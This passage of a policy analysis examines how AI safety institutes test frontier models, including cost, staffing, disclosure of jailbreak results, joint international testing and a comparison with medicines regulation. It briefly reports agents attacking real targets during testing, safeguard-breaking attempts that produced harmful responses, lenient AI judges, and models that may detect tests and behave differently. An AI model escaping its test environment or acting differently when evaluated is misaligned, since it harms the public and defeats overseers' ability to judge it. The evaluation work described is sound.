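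The problem gets worse when companies release models together. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the French institute's advice for such cases, which is to ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. If a company planned to publish the weights of one of three new models, an institute should probably test that model first, because the other two companies could still act on a late result.

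Running the models can be cheap, but checking what they did takes a lot of time. AISI estimates that ten attempts at a simulated network attack with Claude Opus 4.6 would cost about $850. Ten attempts at 100 million tokens each can use a billion tokens. If only one token in a hundred were new text that someone should read, that would still be about 7.5 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 500 hours to read them, or about 12 working weeks. AISI therefore uses AI models to search transcripts, but people have to catch the mistakes those models make.

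Testing an open-weight model requires powerful hardware, because the institute has to run the model itself. Some tests also need secure facilities to stop agents from reaching the internet and to protect classified information. After agents attacked real targets in July 2026, AISI took about two months to improve its test environment and resume most of its work, and more money could not have made up for the lost time.

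Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has attracted leading technical staff although it pays less than the private sector. It offers them early access to the best models, plenty of computing power and a chance to serve the public, and in 2024 it opened an office in San Francisco to recruit there. Its technical staff grew from just over 30 in May 2024 to more than 100. By contrast, the Centre for Future Generations found that the EU's AI Office still had no head of its safety unit and no chief scientist more than 100 days after its launch.

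But if early access helps attract people to AISI, losing that access could leave the institute with fewer staff as well as less evidence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against spreading the staff too thinly, for example by turning AISI into a research funder. AISI already runs a programme with outside partners to fund AI alignment research, and the programme had raised £27 million by February 2026.

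### What to publish and what to keep secret

Canada's institute favours publishing by default. In *What information should AI evaluators share?* (July 2026), Canada's industry ministry, ISED, asks evaluators to disclose a test's purpose and methods, the exact version of the model, any ties to the developer and the uncertainty in the results. For example, a score of 83 correct answers out of 100 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74 to 89 per cent, so a rival model that scores 87 is not clearly better.

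The Canadian institute would withhold jailbreak methods, dangerous technical details and a large share of the test questions. It suggests giving more detail to developers and trusted public bodies than to the general public.

| Who gets the full result | What they can do with it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Repair the fault | Customers and other governments cannot judge how serious it was |
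| Security agencies | Warn defenders and look for attackers using the method | Courts, most legislators and outside scientists cannot check the result |
| Other institutes | Repeat the test | Each additional recipient might leak the method |
| Everyone | Check the reasoning and compare products | Attackers can copy the method, and developers can train models on the questions |

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, takes the opposite default for biology. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes sharing information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so is safe. This caution is reasonable for a recipe that nobody could withdraw once it was public. But the Forum's members also have a commercial interest in keeping bad results private, so someone other than the developer should decide whether a result is dangerous or merely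 embarrassing.

Secrecy has already kept outsiders from judging how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was. A judge can read secret evidence in private, and some legislators can get classified briefings, but neither can easily tell whether the testers made a mistake. Scientists could check for mistakes, but they would need the transcripts and a chance to repeat the test.

Publishing results without naming the models is a compromise that is not always useful. Raconteur, a business magazine, describes AISI results for 22 unnamed models, in which 1.8 million attempts to break the models' safeguards produced more than 62,000 harmful responses. The results show that the problem is widespread, but a hospital, for example, cannot use them to choose a model.

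An institute should usually publish the score and general method of a test, and have another institute check the secret parts. The second institute should run the test itself, because reading the first one's report would not reveal an error in the first one's software. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, recommends that the UK and US institutes share some kinds of information with their international partners, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

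### What the institutes learned by testing together

Institutes compare methods through a network that began in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing, with Britain as coordinator.

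For the network's first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, the same public tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports these scores out of 100:

| Institute | School mathematics, first result | School mathematics, corrected | Reading comprehension |
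|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The mathematics scores first differed by 6.5 points. The institutes compared their code and transcripts, and traced the gap to different limits on answer length and different software for extracting the final answer. After they corrected for these differences, the gap was 1.6 points.

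The reading scores differed because the American team had the model reason step by step and spent more time improving the instructions it was given. If a law had set a threshold of 80, the American institute would have reported that the model crossed it and the others would have reported that it did not, without any of them making a mistake. A threshold therefore has to specify how hard testers should try to raise the model's score.

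*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the second exercise, which tested models in ten languages in February 2025. The third tested agents, and the institutes published a summary that July. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that on about half the tasks in one set of hacking tasks, two models each succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. If a team had allowed only one attempt per task, its results would have depended partly on chance.

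The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. The institute later found that stronger models improved a lot with higher limits, so a limit that is high enough for one generation of models may be too low for the next. The models in the joint exercise also ran into faults in the test machines on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, which may have made them look less capable than they were.

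In another part of the exercise, two AI judges assessed whether agents had behaved safely. One disagreed with human graders in about 23 per cent of cases and the other in about 28 per cent, and in most languages the judges were more lenient than the humans. An institute that used only AI judges could therefore have reported that the agents were safer than they were. Adan and colleagues note that the judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

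Joint testing exercises do not make every member institute able to test models alone. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises. Canada is much richer than Kenya, so national wealth does not fully explain which institutes ran models. The United States did not take part in the third exercise.

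### What the members agreed in 2026

The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) lists eight points on which the members agree. Evaluators should decide a test's purpose beforehand, match the model's setup to that purpose and make the test repeatable. They should check the results for faults, state the uncertainty and report each test separately, with main findings that a non-specialist can understand. They should also consider different languages and cultures.

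The members left five questions open:

- whether every test should start from a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm
- what to test first when time and money are short
- what information to share
- how closely reports should follow a common template
- how to test a complete AI system as well as the model inside it

They also did not agree on a minimum number of attempts, a token budget or a score at which a government should act, so two institutes could follow all eight points and still give their ministers conflicting advice.

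The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first joint guidance in July. *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way, but allows different instructions for each model when the aim is to find its best performance. Tailoring the instructions is sensible because those that suit one model may hold another back. However, evaluators who put more work into one model's instructions could make it look more capable than its rivals.

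The guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of capabilities. It leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, unprompted behaviour, trials with people and the interpretation of results. These kinds of evidence mattered most to governments in 2026. The members plan to work on agents next.

### How medicines regulators differ

A company that wants to sell a new medicine must give the regulator evidence that it is safe and effective. *Safety first?* explains that companies may help choose what a clinical trial measures, but the regulator sets the standard and decides whether the medicine goes on sale. AISI cannot set such a standard or refuse approval.

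If AISI runs out of time to finish testing a model, the company can release it anyway, whereas an inconclusive drug trial normally keeps a medicine off the market.

A medicines regulator also needs less capacity for each product than an institute that does its own testing, because the company runs the trials and the regulator checks them. Companies often help fund the regulator through fees, which the Ada Lovelace Institute also suggests for AI. It estimates that an established safety regulator typically costs more than £100 million a year. AISI has £66 million. Fees can also create a conflict of interest, but a company that dislikes a result cannot withhold a compulsory fee the way it can withdraw voluntary access.

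AI testing is only partly comparable to drug trials. Doctors prescribe a medicine for particular illnesses at particular doses, while people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Developers may also change a model or its safeguards within days, whereas an approved medicine stays the same. A trial with a few thousand patients can detect a common side effect, but no trial can measure the chance that one user in a hundred million will cause a disaster. Unlike a drug, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

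AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too new to certify a system as safe. A regulator that had to certify models would therefore either approve them on weak evidence, which might give the public false confidence, or refuse almost all of them. A regulator could avoid this by requiring companies to pass specified tests and fix specified faults, without declaring their models safe.

The comparison works better for a product with one purpose, such as a system that helps doctors read scans, because the regulator knows who the patients are and can weigh the benefits against the errors. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted AISI to help other regulators test such products. Those tests would not show whether a criminal could use the underlying model to attack the hospital, so AISI would still have to test the model itself.
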